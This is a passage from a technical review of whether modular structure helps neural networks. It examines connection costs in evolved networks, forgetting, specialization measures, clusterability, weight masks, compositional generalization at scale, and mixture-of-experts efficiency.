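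Part of the rise in Q probably comes from sparsity alone. Clune and colleagues repeated the experiment with a task that has no separate halves, in which the network decides whether any four pixels are on. The connection cost raised modularity there too, but less than in the original task. This fits McDiarmid and Skerman's proof that sparse random networks can have a high Q. The separation of left and right inputs is better evidence of meaningful modules. So is the finding that in 39% of runs with the connection cost, one unit solved the left subproblem perfectly and another solved the right, which never happened without the cost.

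The fast adaptation also depends heavily on the choice of new goal. Suppose one unit outputs 1 if the left half contains an object and −1 otherwise, and another unit does the same for the right half. The final unit adds the two signals and a constant of −1, and outputs yes if the total is at least 0, which happens only when both halves contain an object. A single mutation that raises the constant to 0 makes one object enough, which changes "both" to "either". A new goal that required different patterns on each half could not be reached by such a simple change.

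Altenberg (2005) argues that the advantages biologists attribute to modularity depend on whether the ways organisms can vary align with the directions in which selection pushes them. Modules can make this alignment easier to reach but do not guarantee it. Likewise, in Bahdanau and colleagues' artificial tasks, networks with the correct modules but the wrong connections did worse than networks without modules.

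A connection cost can also speed up adaptation without making networks more modular. In *The Evolutionary Origins of Hierarchy*, Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2016) found that the cost produces hierarchy, in which small modules combine into larger ones. They then evolved networks with a connection cost while selecting against modularity. These networks were no more modular than networks evolved for performance alone, but they were more hierarchical, solved more of the subproblems and adapted faster to a new goal. On the original goal, networks with and without a connection cost reached similar final performance, but those with the cost reached it sooner.

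Different pressures toward modularity can add up. Clune and colleagues got more modular networks when they combined the connection cost with changing goals than when they used the cost alone. *On the role of sparseness in the evolution of modularity* (2018) found that selecting gene networks for two patterns of gene activity made them modular, and that sparseness and random disturbances of the networks' starting states each strengthened this effect.

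### Learning without forgetting

A network that learns a second task often forgets the first, because learning changes the weights that stored it. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills* (Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune, 2015) tested whether modules reduce it by simulating an animal that has to learn which foods are safe. In summer the animal meets four foods, two nutritious and two poisonous, and in winter four others. Each season lasts five days, and the animal lives for three years. Which foods are poisonous varies at random between lifetimes, so the animal cannot inherit the answers.

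Evolution sets the wiring and starting weights, and a simple learning rule then changes the weights during the animal's life. Some units are neuromodulatory, meaning their signals turn learning up or down in other parts of the network. An animal that chooses its food perfectly scores 1, while one that eats everything or nothing scores 0.5.

The median score was 0.94 for networks that evolved with a connection cost and 0.78 for those without. To check whether memory explained the difference, Ellefsen and colleagues repeated the experiment but reset the learned weights to random values after every season. Both groups then scored 0.91. The networks without the cost did better with the resets, apparently because what they had learned in earlier seasons had been interfering with new learning.

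This is good evidence that a connection cost reduced forgetting in these networks, but it doesn't show that modularity was the reason. The two groups differed only slightly in modularity, with a median Q of 0.25 against 0.20, and much more in their number of connections, with medians of 35.5 and 82. Performance correlated more strongly with sparsity than with modularity, and Ellefsen and colleagues say they cannot rule out sparsity as the cause. Having separate input units for summer and winter foods may also have helped, because it divided the task in advance.

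Modular wiring also helped little by itself. When Ellefsen and colleagues removed the neuromodulatory units, networks with a connection cost reached a higher Q of 0.33 but scored only 0.72. Without a signal to control where learning happens, new learning can overwrite old skills even in a well-separated network. An engineer who divides a network to prevent forgetting would likewise need to protect the modules that hold old skills, for instance by freezing their weights.

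### When modules specialize

The argument that modules limit damage or forgetting assumes that each module does a distinct job, which may not be true even when modules are well separated. In Béna and Goodman's two-module digit network, fairly strong separation produced only weak specialization. They measured specialization in three ways, with broadly similar results. First, they trained a small extra network to identify each digit from a single module's activity. Second, they disabled a module and measured how much worse such an extra network became at identifying each digit. Third, they held one digit fixed, varied the other and measured how much a module's activity changed.

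Béna and Goodman then varied the data, the size of the network and its architecture to find out when specialization does appear. The data had to contain separable parts. When the two digits were often the same, recognizing one often revealed the other, and the modules specialized less. When the modules received letters from two different sets instead of digits from the same set, they specialized more.

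Scarce resources also encouraged specialization. When each module saw only its own digit, the number of links between the modules mattered most, because information about the other digit could arrive only through those links. Module size mattered most when both modules saw both digits, and they specialized once each was too small to recognize two digits by itself. In these experiments, the spare capacity that designers usually provide was the condition least favorable to specialization.

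The way the network produced its answer also affected the specialization scores, though less obviously. When each module had its own output and the network used the more confident one, one module often ended up determining all the answers while the other passed it information. The deciding module needed information about both digits, so it scored as unspecialized even though the modules had divided the work. The measures tested only for a division by digit and could not detect this one.

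Specialization also changed from moment to moment. It dropped as soon as well-connected modules began to communicate, and with noisy images it kept falling as they exchanged more information. If one digit appeared before the other, both modules at first specialized in that digit. The same network can therefore look specialized or unspecialized depending on when it is measured. Béna and Goodman stress that their networks are small and their tasks simple, so larger systems might behave differently.

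### Noise as a pressure toward modules

The noise in real neurons tends to grow with their activity. Qian and colleagues used this kind of noise to encourage modules in networks trained by gradient descent. Their network had four inputs, three fully connected hidden layers of 32 units, and four outputs that each depended on one input. During training they added random noise to every hidden unit. The network learned to separate the four input-output channels when the noise grew with a unit's activity, but it formed no modules when the noise had a constant size.

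They then derived a penalty that has a similar effect without any randomness. For each connection, it multiplies the squared weight by a measure of the activity of the unit that sends the signal:

penalty = sum over connections of (weight)² × |activity|^α

With α = 0, activity has no influence and the formula reduces to an ordinary penalty on squared weights. With α = 1, the penalty corresponds to Poisson noise, whose variance grows in proportion to activity. With α = 2, it corresponds to noise whose variance grows with the square of the activity.

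Suppose two signals, x1 and x2, pass through two hidden units to two outputs. In the modular version, each unit carries one signal. In the mixed version, the units carry 0.71·x1 + 0.71·x2 and 0.71·x1 − 0.71·x2, and the next layer separates them again. The squared outgoing weights add up to 2 in both versions, so an ordinary weight penalty is the same for both. But if x1 is 1 and x2 is 0, the penalty with α = 1 is 1 for the modular version and about 1.41 for the mixed one, because both mixed units are active. When all inputs were active at once, a purely linear network stayed mixed, and modules appeared only in networks with nonlinear units.

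As Qian and colleagues increased the noise in a small network, its modules became clearer but its error on the task rose. Noise also slows learning, unlike the penalty.

Modules made the networks more robust to noise. The first output of a modular network depends only on the first input. A mixed network can give the same answer while also using the other inputs, if their contributions cancel exactly, but random noise upsets the cancellation. With enough training data, networks trained with the new penalty had lower error under noise than networks trained with an ordinary weight penalty, and this advantage appeared together with the modules. This supports the claim that modules limit damage, although Qian and colleagues tested the networks with the same kind of noise they had used to derive the penalty.

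They tested compositional generalization separately, with networks that they had divided by hand. One task was to learn a bell-shaped surface over two inputs:

f(x1, x2) = exp[−2(x1² + x2²)]

Training used only points where x1 and x2 had the same sign, and the test used points where the signs differed. The modular network, which processed each input in its own module before combining the results, did almost as well on the test points as on the training points. A fully connected network did much worse on the test points, and so did a network that had the same later layers as the modular one but mixed the inputs in its first layer.

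The modular network was trained on positive and negative values of each input, but never in these combinations. If its modules learned x1² and x2², it could handle the new quadrants without further data. But the training data did not require this solution, so generalization was likely but not certain even with the correct division. In about two or three runs out of 20, the modules learned squares that kept the input's sign, such as +0.25 for 0.5 and −0.25 for −0.5. The rest of the network can correct for this when both inputs have the same sign, but when the signs differ, the two contributions wrongly cancel. Qian and colleagues excluded the highest and lowest losses when they averaged their results, which removed these failures from the averages.

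### From evolved networks to trained ones

Most of the evidence that modules speed up adaptation comes from searches that make random changes. Most mutations do harm, so confining each one to one part of a network limits the damage. Gradient descent calculates a useful direction for all the weights together, which makes this protection less important. Interference can still occur during training, as Liu and colleagues' experiment with rare skills showed, but we can't infer how much modularity helps there from how much it helps in simulated evolution.

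The evolved networks were also tiny. A retina network had at most 129 adjustable weights and thresholds, and Ellefsen and colleagues' networks had at most 150 connections. Selection in the retina task used all 256 possible inputs, which left no new ones for testing generalization. The perfect scores show that the connection cost helped evolution fit a complete table of answers, but they are not evidence that a modular network learns from fewer examples.

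Brains and computers also use resources differently. A brain has to grow, maintain and power every connection, so the clearest benefit of modularity for a brain is that it reduces the material and energy needed for wiring. In an ordinary computer program, a weight of zero usually takes up as much memory and arithmetic as any other weight, and a unit has no physical location that would make its connections long or short. Artificial networks therefore largely miss this benefit, unless the program can skip whole modules.

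Someone who finds the biological analogy persuasive can reply that designers are free to add the missing pressure against connections. Regularization, the use of penalties or noise to favor some solutions over others, can steer training toward modular networks, and designers already penalize connections to make networks easier to interpret. The reply is sound in principle, since Qian and colleagues' penalty produced modules under gradient descent. Dropout, a common method that switches off random units during training, had a similar effect in their experiments.

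But simply copying the biological connection cost is often not enough to make a network modular. According to Clune and colleagues, Jacobs and Jordan (1992) obtained more modular networks by penalizing long connections, but the result did not recur with other learning methods. Béna and Goodman mention two more recent studies that penalized connection costs but needed an additional technique to produce modules. In Qian and colleagues' comparison, a standard penalty on squared weights left the network mixed, and a penalty on the absolute size of the weights made it sparse but not modular. The mutual-information penalty in *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Minimization* did separate the activity of two groups of units, but the designers had chosen the groups in advance. Without the penalty, the groups' activity stayed mixed even though the task was separable.

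The biological case applies more directly to neuromorphic chips, which imitate neurons in hardware. These chips have limited energy and limited communication between units, so a modular design could be worthwhile even if it didn't improve learning.

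## Do large networks become modular without being made to?

A designer has little reason to impose a division that ordinary training would produce anyway. Researchers have looked for such divisions inside monolithic networks and have also tested whether large monolithic networks can handle new combinations of familiar elements, regardless of their internal structure. A network can do well on one of these tests and badly on the other.

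### Groups in the weights

The simplest way to look for modules is to ignore what a network does and examine its connections. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, treated each unit as a node and the absolute size of each weight as the strength of a link. An algorithm then divided the units into groups with strong links inside and weak links between. They scored the division with the n-cut:

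n-cut = sum over groups of (link strength leaving the group) / (total link strength at the group's units)

Dividing the n-cut by the number of groups gives roughly the share of link strength that crosses between groups. For example, if one link joins two triangles, the link strengths at each triangle's nodes add up to 7, and 1 of that 7 goes to the other triangle. The n-cut is therefore 2/7, and the share is 1/7, or 14%.

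A sparse network can get a low n-cut by chance, just as it can get a high Q. Filan and colleagues therefore compared each trained network with copies in which they had shuffled the weights within every layer. In one experiment, they trained networks on handwritten digits, pruned 90% of the weights and searched for ten groups. About 71% of the link strength crossed between groups, compared with 74% in the shuffled copies. With dropout during training, the figures were 67% and 74%. All 20 networks had a lower n-cut than every one of their 320 shuffled copies, so the difference is real but small. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), which describes similar experiments, calls the trained networks "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

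The groups seem to come from learning, not just from repeated weight updates, because in experiments with random images the groups developed as the network became able to fit the data. Large networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet were also more modular than 99 of 100 shuffled copies. Mid-sized image networks usually did not reach that level unless they were trained with both dropout and pruning.

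Filan and colleagues also tried a task with two natural halves, in which the network received two digits side by side and had to output the last digit of their sum. Relative to their own shuffled copies, these networks were more modular than networks that received two digits of the same class, but their n-cut itself was no lower.

None of these scores measures what the groups do. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) describes how to test this by disabling the units in one group and comparing the damage with that from disabling a random group. The comparison is necessary because removing almost any units does some harm.

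### Finding a function and removing it

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, instead started with a function and looked for the weights that perform it. They argue that units mostly just carry signals, and that two functions can pass through the same units while using different weights. Their method freezes a trained network and gives every weight a switch that keeps or removes it. Gradient descent then adjusts the switches on examples of only one function, while a penalty favors removing weights. The weights that remain, called a mask, form a subnetwork for that function.

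They looked for specialization, which means using different weights for different functions, and reuse, which means using the same weights whenever the same function is needed. To test specialization, they trained networks to either add or multiply two numbers, keeping only the last two digits of the result. Both operations used the same input and output units. The masks overlapped near the inputs and outputs but much less in the hidden layers, so the networks specialized to some degree.

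To test reuse, Csordás and colleagues gave a network four numbers, a, b, c and d, and had it output a + b on one set of outputs and c + d on another. One adding circuit would have been enough for both sums. They gave an ordinary feedforward network the two pairs in separate passes so that it could use the same circuit for both. The table shows this network's accuracy after they removed different sets of weights.

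| Weights kept | Accuracy on a + b | Accuracy on c + d |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 100% |
| Mask for a + b | 100% | 1% |
| Everything except the mask for a + b | 20% | 94% |
| Mask for c + d | 1% | 100% |
| Everything except the mask for c + d | 92% | 21% |

Deleting everything the network needed for the first sum barely affected the second, so the network had learned addition twice. A recurrent network showed the same pattern even more clearly.

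To share one adder, the network would have to bring c and d to the place where it adds a and b, encode them the same way, and then carry the answer to different outputs. An ordinary network has no separate mechanism for moving numbers around, so the weights that move them also tend to change them. Gradient descent can instead improve each pair's path from its own inputs to its own outputs. Two copies give the same loss as one, so training doesn't favor a single copy.

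Separate copies of the same operation each learn from less data than a shared one would. There are 10,000 sums of two two-digit numbers, counting leading zeros. Suppose training showed half of them only as a + b and the other half only as c + d. A shared adder could learn from all 10,000, while each separate copy would learn from only 5,000 and have to generalize to the rest.

Spare capacity seems to make duplication more likely. When Csordás and colleagues trained a network on a series of digit tasks that differed only in how the pixels were scrambled, it shared few weights between tasks until it ran out of free ones. Béna and Goodman also found that scarce resources change how work is divided among modules, but in their experiments scarcity encouraged specialization rather than sharing.

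Csordás and colleagues also examined networks that had learned all of SCAN, a set of commands such as "jump twice" that the network translates into moves. They trained a mask on a subset in which other actions were combined with other words but "jump" never was. If the network had one general rule for "twice", the mask should have kept it. But the masked network did much worse on combinations with "jump", and the mask had removed almost half of the last-layer weights for the jump output. The network apparently used weights specific to particular combinations. This evidence is less direct than the addition test, because training a mask can itself discard weights that a fairly general solution still needs.

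*Break It Down* (Lepori, Serre and Pavlick, 2023) applied a similar method to larger networks and found more modular structure. In one task, the network saw four images, each with two shapes, and had to pick the odd one out. In the other three, one shape was inside the other and touching it. A network could learn this arrangement as a single template or check "inside" and "touching" separately. The researchers trained a mask to select the weights for one of the two checks, then removed those weights from the full network. If the checks are separate, removing the weights for "inside" should mainly reduce accuracy when the odd image violates only "inside".

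Lepori and colleagues found this pattern in many of their image networks and in small language models that checked grammatical agreement. In a task that depended on both whether shapes touched and how many there were, the networks handled touching in a small subnetwork but spread counting more widely. Masks can find apparent structure even in untrained networks, so the researchers repeated the analysis with random weights. Three of the image results, including the one for counting, did not differ significantly from this control. Pretraining on general text made the language models more consistently modular, but pretraining did not have this effect on the image networks.

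These findings do not contradict the double-addition result. Lepori and colleagues showed that a network can specialize by keeping two different checks apart. They did not test whether it reuses the same "inside" circuit everywhere it needs one, and they leave open how separate subnetworks relate to compositional generalization. Specialization is easy to confuse with reuse. Wang, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Position*, cite Csordás and colleagues among the evidence that modern networks contain sub-circuits for reusable functions, although that study looked for reuse and did not find it.

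### Generalizing without built-in modules

Duplicate circuits would matter less if a big enough network handled new combinations anyway. Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, tested this with ordinary feedforward networks, on the kind of task that Schug and colleagues had earlier used for modular ones. Each task is itself a small network whose first layer is a mixture of modules:

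y = Ω · ReLU(z1·Θ1·x + z2·Θ2·x + ... + zM·ΘM·x)

Here x is a list of 16 numbers, and the modules Θ (tables of weights) and amounts z mean the same as in Schug and colleagues' formula. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and Ω is an output layer that all tasks share. A task uses at most K of the M modules, each in an amount between 0.5 and 1, and the amounts of the other modules are zero. There are 560 ways to choose three modules out of 16, and 906,192 ways to choose six out of 32.

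The student network received x and a description of the task, and had to produce y. Redhardt and colleagues held back between 12.5% and 99.9% of the tasks for testing. They drew new values of x throughout training, so the student never ran short of examples of any training task. They scored the student's answers with R², which is 1 for perfect answers and 0 for answers no better than always giving the average.

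Generalization improved with more training tasks, whether these came from adding modules, combining more modules per task or holding back fewer tasks. The number of training tasks needed to score above 0.95 grew more slowly than the number of possible tasks, so the students needed to see a smaller share of the possible tasks as their number grew. Transformers needed fewer training tasks than feedforward networks.

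Larger networks also generalized better, provided there were enough training tasks, even though a larger network can memorize more tasks separately. The form of the description mattered little. With up to three modules out of 16, the score was 1.00 when the description listed the amounts directly or put them into words, and 0.97 when the student received only a few solved examples of the task. Redhardt and colleagues found the same trends in a second family of tasks, in which an agent in a grid world had to follow a mixture of preferences.

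They also proved that a compact solution exists. For a fixed accuracy, a feedforward network can approximate the whole family with a number of neurons that grows only in proportion to M. The proof builds the network in steps:

1. The first layer mixes the modules. Each entry of the mixed table is a sum of module entries weighted by the amounts z, so addition is enough.
2. The next layers multiply the mixed entries by x. They use the identity ab = [(a + b)² − (a − b)²]/4, which for 3 and 5 gives (64 − 4)/4 = 15.
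3. A ReLU network cannot square a number exactly, but it can approximate the curve with straight segments. Ten equal segments between 0 and 1 keep the error below about 0.0025, and doubling their number cuts it to a quarter.
4. The last layers add up the products and apply the ReLU and Ω.

The number of segments depends on the accuracy and not on M, whereas memorizing every task would take capacity proportional to the number of combinations. Redhardt and colleagues suggest that gradient descent tends to find simple solutions, and that the general solution becomes the simpler one as M grows. That is a plausible explanation of their results, but the theorem shows only that a solution exists, not that training will find it.

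More tasks did not help when they covered the modules poorly. The students failed when one module was absent from all training tasks. They also did badly when the modules formed two sets that training never mixed, which violates the connection condition that Schug and colleagues had found for modular students. No architecture can guarantee success in that case, because two different families of tasks can give identical answers on all the training tasks. A few very common modules did no harm, but a few very rare ones did, plausibly because a network can memorize the few tasks in which a rare module appears.

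Schug and colleagues' monolithic networks had failed on new combinations of this kind. Those networks had to adjust their weights to each new task, whereas Redhardt and colleagues' student networks received a description of the task as an input. This difference may explain part of the improvement.

Success on new tasks also doesn't show that the students contained modules. Redhardt and colleagues trained a linear decoder to recover the amounts z from weighted sums of the hidden units' activity. The decoder worked better on networks that generalized better. The same was true, less strongly, of four image generators given prompts such as a panda with melons for eyes in a Hawaiian shirt. Information about each part could be read separately, but it could still be spread across many units, and the study did not test whether a module could be removed without harming the rest.

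### More images or more combinations

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) seem at first to disagree about scale in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* They trained a standard image network to name two properties of each image, such as a digit and its color. When each property had three values and each value appeared in one training combination, accuracy on new combinations stayed 60 to 80% below accuracy on familiar ones, even with four times as many training images.

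In that setup, every 3 might be red and every 5 blue. The network can then name the digit from its color alone, and adding more red 3s will not correct this. Adding more combinations did help. When training covered less than about 10% of the combinations, the networks did no better than chance on the rest. Between 25% and 75%, accuracy on new combinations was about 60 to 80%, and above 75% it exceeded 90% on most of the datasets. These figures are generous because Uselis and colleagues used the test images to choose when to stop training.

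The two studies largely agree, because they increased the data in different ways. Redhardt and colleagues added new tasks, which are new combinations, while Uselis and colleagues' fourfold increase repeated the old ones. The studies still differ in how much of the space training had to cover, but 75% of a ten-by-ten grid of digits and colors is only 75 combinations, whereas 1% of 906,192 is about 9,000. Redhardt and colleagues' student networks also received a description of the parts, while the image networks had to learn to identify digits and colors from the pixels.

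Uselis and colleagues found that networks which generalized well represented a combination roughly as the sum of one pattern of activity for the digit and another for the color. They proved that if the representation is exactly such a sum, and the patterns are sufficiently independent, two combinations per value are enough for a classifier to handle all the others. For example, the pattern for a blue 3 equals the blue 5 pattern plus the red 3 pattern minus the red 5 pattern. A sum of small functions reduces the number of combinations needed in the same way. But the networks developed such representations only after seeing most of the combinations.

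Pretraining on huge collections of images provides some of this structure. Uselis and colleagues trained small classifiers on features from CLIP and DINO, two widely used kinds of pretrained image model. The classifiers did better on new combinations than networks trained from scratch, but they still improved as they saw more combinations. Even a very large dataset can lack variety. LAION-400M contains about 400 million captioned images, but most pairs of nouns and adjectives never occur in it, including plausible ones like "melted apple".

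### Two theorems that seem to conflict

Jarvis and colleagues proved that a monolithic linear network never fully learns the systematic mapping. Redhardt and colleagues, working from almost entirely different assumptions, proved that a monolithic network can represent a whole compositional family.

| | Jarvis and colleagues | Redhardt and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Linear, two layers | Nonlinear, several layers |
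| Inputs | Shared features and a label unique to each object | Numbers and a description made of shared parts |
| Required outputs | Features and individual labels | The result of the combined modules |
| Standard | No influence of the labels at all | A small enough error |
| Subject of the theorem | What gradient descent learns | What some network can compute |

A linear network could not perform Redhardt and colleagues' tasks, which require multiplying z by x, but the difference in inputs matters more. The individual labels in Jarvis and colleagues' data give the network a second way to reduce the loss. In Redhardt and colleagues' tasks, the modules in a description recur in other tasks, so no single part of the input identifies the answer. A network could use such a shortcut only by relying on a whole combination of modules.

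The studies also use different standards. Even a network trained on all eight of Jarvis and colleagues' objects fails their test, although it gets nearly the right answers from the features alone. Redhardt and colleagues would count a student with an R² of 0.95 on new tasks as a success, although it would fall short of an exact systematic mapping.

So a monolithic network can generalize well to new combinations without completely separating the parts. How well it generalizes depends on how many one-off clues the data contain. Ordinary text has both kinds of input, since some words recur everywhere and some names appear in a single document. Neither theorem covers that mixture in a large nonlinear network.

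### The argument from scale

The best-known case for leaving structure out is *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton describes how researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision built their own understanding of the problem into their systems. This helped at first, but general methods that could use more computing power eventually performed better. He concluded that designers should build in ways of finding structure rather than the structure people think they have found.

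Redhardt and colleagues' results fit this argument well, and so does the success of general language models over many architectures designed for compositional generalization. But more computing power does not supply a missing combination, as the image experiments show, and the successful general methods also contain some enforced structure. A convolutional network applies the same small filter at every position in an image, and a transformer applies the same feed-forward weights to every token. Both designs impose reuse, which Csordás and colleagues' networks did not develop on their own. Sutton's examples are therefore stronger evidence against building in detailed knowledge of one task than against building in a general rule such as "use the same weights everywhere".

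In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) dispute the related hope that good internal organization develops by itself as models grow. They suspect that conventional training tends to produce a "fractured entangled representation". A representation is fractured if the network stores one idea in several disconnected copies, and entangled if behaviors that should be independent affect each other. The double-addition network is a small example of fracture, even though its answers were perfect.

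Kumar and colleagues' main evidence is a pair of networks whose pictures of a skull look identical. One evolved on Picbreeder, the source of Do and colleagues' pictures. They trained the other by gradient descent to copy the picture, using the same layered architecture but starting from random weights. In the evolved network, most units show symmetric patterns from the early layers on, and changing a single weight can widen the mouth or close one eye. In the trained network, the two sides become symmetric only in the final layer, and changing a weight usually distorts the whole picture.

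Kumar and colleagues changed many weights together in random directions to test whether the trained network is just as orderly but spreads each feature over many units. The evolved skull still varied in more meaningful ways than the trained one. The comparison shows that networks with the same perfect output can be very different internally.

The comparison with the evolved network is much weaker evidence that disorder harms generalization. The training data covered the whole picture, so there were no new inputs to test. The evolved network also had a different history. It grew from simpler networks over many generations, and people chose its ancestors partly for how they varied. Kumar and colleagues do not blame gradient descent itself.

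For language models, Kumar and colleagues offer examples of behavior. In all three trials of each problem, GPT-3 (2020) correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers but gave 10 instead of 9 for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. This fits the idea of separate counting circuits, though a single circuit disturbed by the surrounding words could make the same mistake. Kumar and colleagues accept that such errors become rarer in larger models but reply that the fracture may remain. That is possible, so only examining the models' internals could settle the matter.

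A better test is to make a network's internal activity more orderly and see whether learning improves. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) did this in *Are UFOs Real?* by adding an autoencoder, a second network that learns to compress and reconstruct the main network's internal activity. The main network's loss penalizes activity that the autoencoder reconstructs poorly, so training favors regular patterns without anyone specifying the network's parts in advance.

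Sheppard and colleagues tried this on division modulo 97, where 1/2 is 49 because 2 × 49 is 98, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 97. Small transformers typically memorize the training examples for such tasks long before they generalize, a delay known as grokking. In one ordinary run, the network fit the training data in under 1,000 steps but took about 79,000 to reach 99% accuracy on new problems. With the best version of the penalty, the median network reached that accuracy in about one-twelfth as many steps as with only weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights.

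The figure includes only the transformer's steps, not the work of training the autoencoder. Division modulo 97 is also an unusually regular task, so it suits a penalty that rewards regularity. Still, the experiment supports part of Kumar and colleagues' case, because pressure toward orderly internals made a network generalize sooner. That pressure did not enforce a division into modules, and the experiment does not show whether it would help a language model trained on ordinary text.

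## Are mixture-of-experts models better because they are modular?

Mixture-of-experts language models are the largest practical test of enforced modularity, since they compete with dense models on ordinary text. They clearly save computation, but this may be mostly because they store more parameters, in which case the saving would be weak evidence about the value of modules.

### How much computation experts save

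Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, trained more than 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters. They measured "efficiency leverage", which is the training compute a dense model needs to reach a given loss, divided by the compute a mixture-of-experts model needs to reach the same loss. A leverage of 2 means that the mixture-of-experts model needs half as much. They fitted this relation:

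leverage = Â^(a + d·log C + β·log G + γ·(log G)²)

C is the training compute in arithmetic operations. G is the granularity, defined as twice the model's width divided by an expert's width, so a higher G means smaller experts and more of them. Â is the share of experts that run for each token plus a constant, 0.0163, which stops the leverage from growing without limit as the share shrinks. The fitted values are a = 1.23, d = −0.0761, β = −0.117 and γ = 0.0167.

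If 3.1% of the experts run, G is 12 and C is 10²², then Â is 0.0473. The exponent is 1.23 − 1.674 − 0.419 + 0.215, or about −0.649, using base-10 logarithms for C and base-2 logarithms for G, which reproduce the published prediction. The leverage is therefore 0.0473^(−0.649) ≈ 7.2. It would fall to about 4.6 with a hundredth of the compute, or to about 5.3 with the original compute but larger experts (G = 2).

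Tian and colleagues checked this prediction by comparing a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters to a mixture-of-experts model that used 0.85 billion parameters per token, both trained on the same trillion tokens. Their final losses were within about 0.01 of each other, and the mixture-of-experts model averaged 45.5 on a set of benchmarks, against 44.0 for the dense model. The mixture-of-experts model used about a seventh of the compute, but it stored 17.5 billion parameters, nearly three times as many as the dense model.

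For a given amount of compute, loss kept falling as the share of active experts shrank, down to 0.8%, the lowest share tested. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (Sarkar, Tang and Zha, 2026) found the same trend in models with up to 79 billion parameters. But sparser models also use processors less efficiently, partly because tokens have to travel between the processors that hold different experts. When Sarkar and colleagues fixed the hardware and time instead of the number of operations, at five days on four servers with Nvidia B200 processors, the sparsest design was no longer the best. A less sparse design had a predicted loss 0.031 nats lower (nats are the unit of loss when it is calculated with natural logarithms).

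Li and colleagues' results seem to contradict both studies. In their models of 2, 3 and 7 billion parameters, the best active share was about 20%, and the 2-billion-parameter models beat a dense one only when the share was between roughly 15% and 48%. The results differ because Li and colleagues kept the stored parameters fixed, so lowering the active share reduced the computation per token, whereas Tian and colleagues kept that computation fixed and lowered the share by adding experts, which increased the stored parameters. A relation fitted in *Towards Principled Design of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models under Memory and Inference Constraints* (2026) is compatible with both results. In it, doubling the total parameters lowers the loss by about 3.5%, while doubling the sparsity raises it by about 1.3%. Adding parameters without adding computation therefore helps, but less than adding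 both.

The saving also depends on having enough text. Tian and colleagues' formulas imply that a dense model trained with 3 × 10²⁰ operations should be trained on about 36 billion tokens, and a mixture-of-experts model with 7.8% of its experts active on about 58 billion. They think this explains why Clark and colleagues concluded in 2022 that the advantage of experts fades in larger models. Clark and colleagues trained every model on the same amount of text, which probably left the mixture-of-experts models undertrained.

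Repeating text only partly substitutes for new text. In *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, Jha, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models with 80 million to 1 billion active parameters and varied how many times the text was repeated. The mixture-of-experts models beat dense models with equal active parameters for up to 16 passes over the text, but did worse at 32. Li and colleagues' models made at most about eight passes, which fits their finding that the validation loss held up. Strong dropout kept the mixture-of-experts models ahead at 64 passes, though no method fully made up for the lack of new text.

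### Knowledge and reasoning

Experts might help more with knowledge than with reasoning, since facts take up storage and reasoning takes computation. Tian and colleagues and Li and colleagues used several of the same benchmarks, so their results offer a rough check of this. The table shows the mixture-of-experts model's gain over the dense one, in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Mainly tests | Tian and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
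|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Knowledge | +2.0 | +1.7 |
| CMMLU | Knowledge, in Chinese | +1.2 | +0.4 |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning | +2.3 | −0.5 |
| BBH | Reasoning | −12.3 | +2.0 |
| GSM8K | School word problems | −1.2 | +2.2 |
| GAOKAO-Math24 | Exam mathematics | +5.5 | +5.8 |

Li and colleagues' two models each stored about 7 billion parameters, and the dense one used nearly twice the training compute. The gains in knowledge were no larger than those in reasoning or mathematics. In Tian and colleagues' comparison, the modular model stored more parameters and did much less computation per token, so the expected pattern should be stronger. The large drop on BBH fits that pattern, but the gains in exam mathematics and on Multi-LogiEval, a test of logical reasoning where the score rose 5.7 points, do not. Each column also compares only one pair of models, so small differences are weak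 evidence.

Among Li and colleagues' other models, before fine-tuning, those with more than 20% of their parameters active did better than the dense model on knowledge tests and worse on reasoning, while those with less than 20% active did worse on both. If idle parameters mainly improved knowledge, the sparsest models should have had the clearest advantage on knowledge tests.

Repeated text seems to hurt knowledge, since MMLU scores fell to the level of guessing. Li and colleagues conclude that it has little effect on reasoning, but individual scores changed a lot in both directions, so I would not base a general rule on them. At the best active share, repetition lowered the score on DROP, a reading test that requires reasoning, from 35.1 to 30.9, and on GSM8K from 15.5 to 11.2. It raised the score on MuSR, a set of puzzles told as stories, from 35.6 to 48.9.

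### Storage, interference and subjects

There are three plausible reasons for the gain in efficiency: the model stores more parameters for the same computation, tokens that need different processing interfere with each other less, or each expert specializes in a subject. The evidence is strongest for the first. In Tian and colleagues' experiments, adding experts lowered the loss with the same computation per token. Jha and colleagues found that a model's tendency to overfit repeated text depended on its total number of parameters. Repetition affected a dense model with 200 million parameters about as strongly as it affected mixture-of-experts models with 158 and 244 million, which used only 80 million per token. The parameters a model doesn't use for a given token therefore seem to add to what it can memorize.

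But extra experts are useful only if different inputs reach different experts. He and colleagues show this with experts so simple that each always outputs the same number. Averaging such experts with fixed weights gives another constant, however many there are. A router can instead choose a different constant for each region of the input. For functions of d inputs between 0 and 1 that change no faster than a rate L, He and colleagues proved that M experts with K active can keep the error below

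L·√d / (2·⌊(M/K)^(1/d)⌋)

where the brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down. With one input, L = 1 and one active expert, the limit is 0.5 for a single expert and 0.0625 for eight. With ten inputs, halving the limit takes 1,024 experts. The gain from storage therefore requires some division of the inputs, but the regions need not correspond to anything a person would call a subject.

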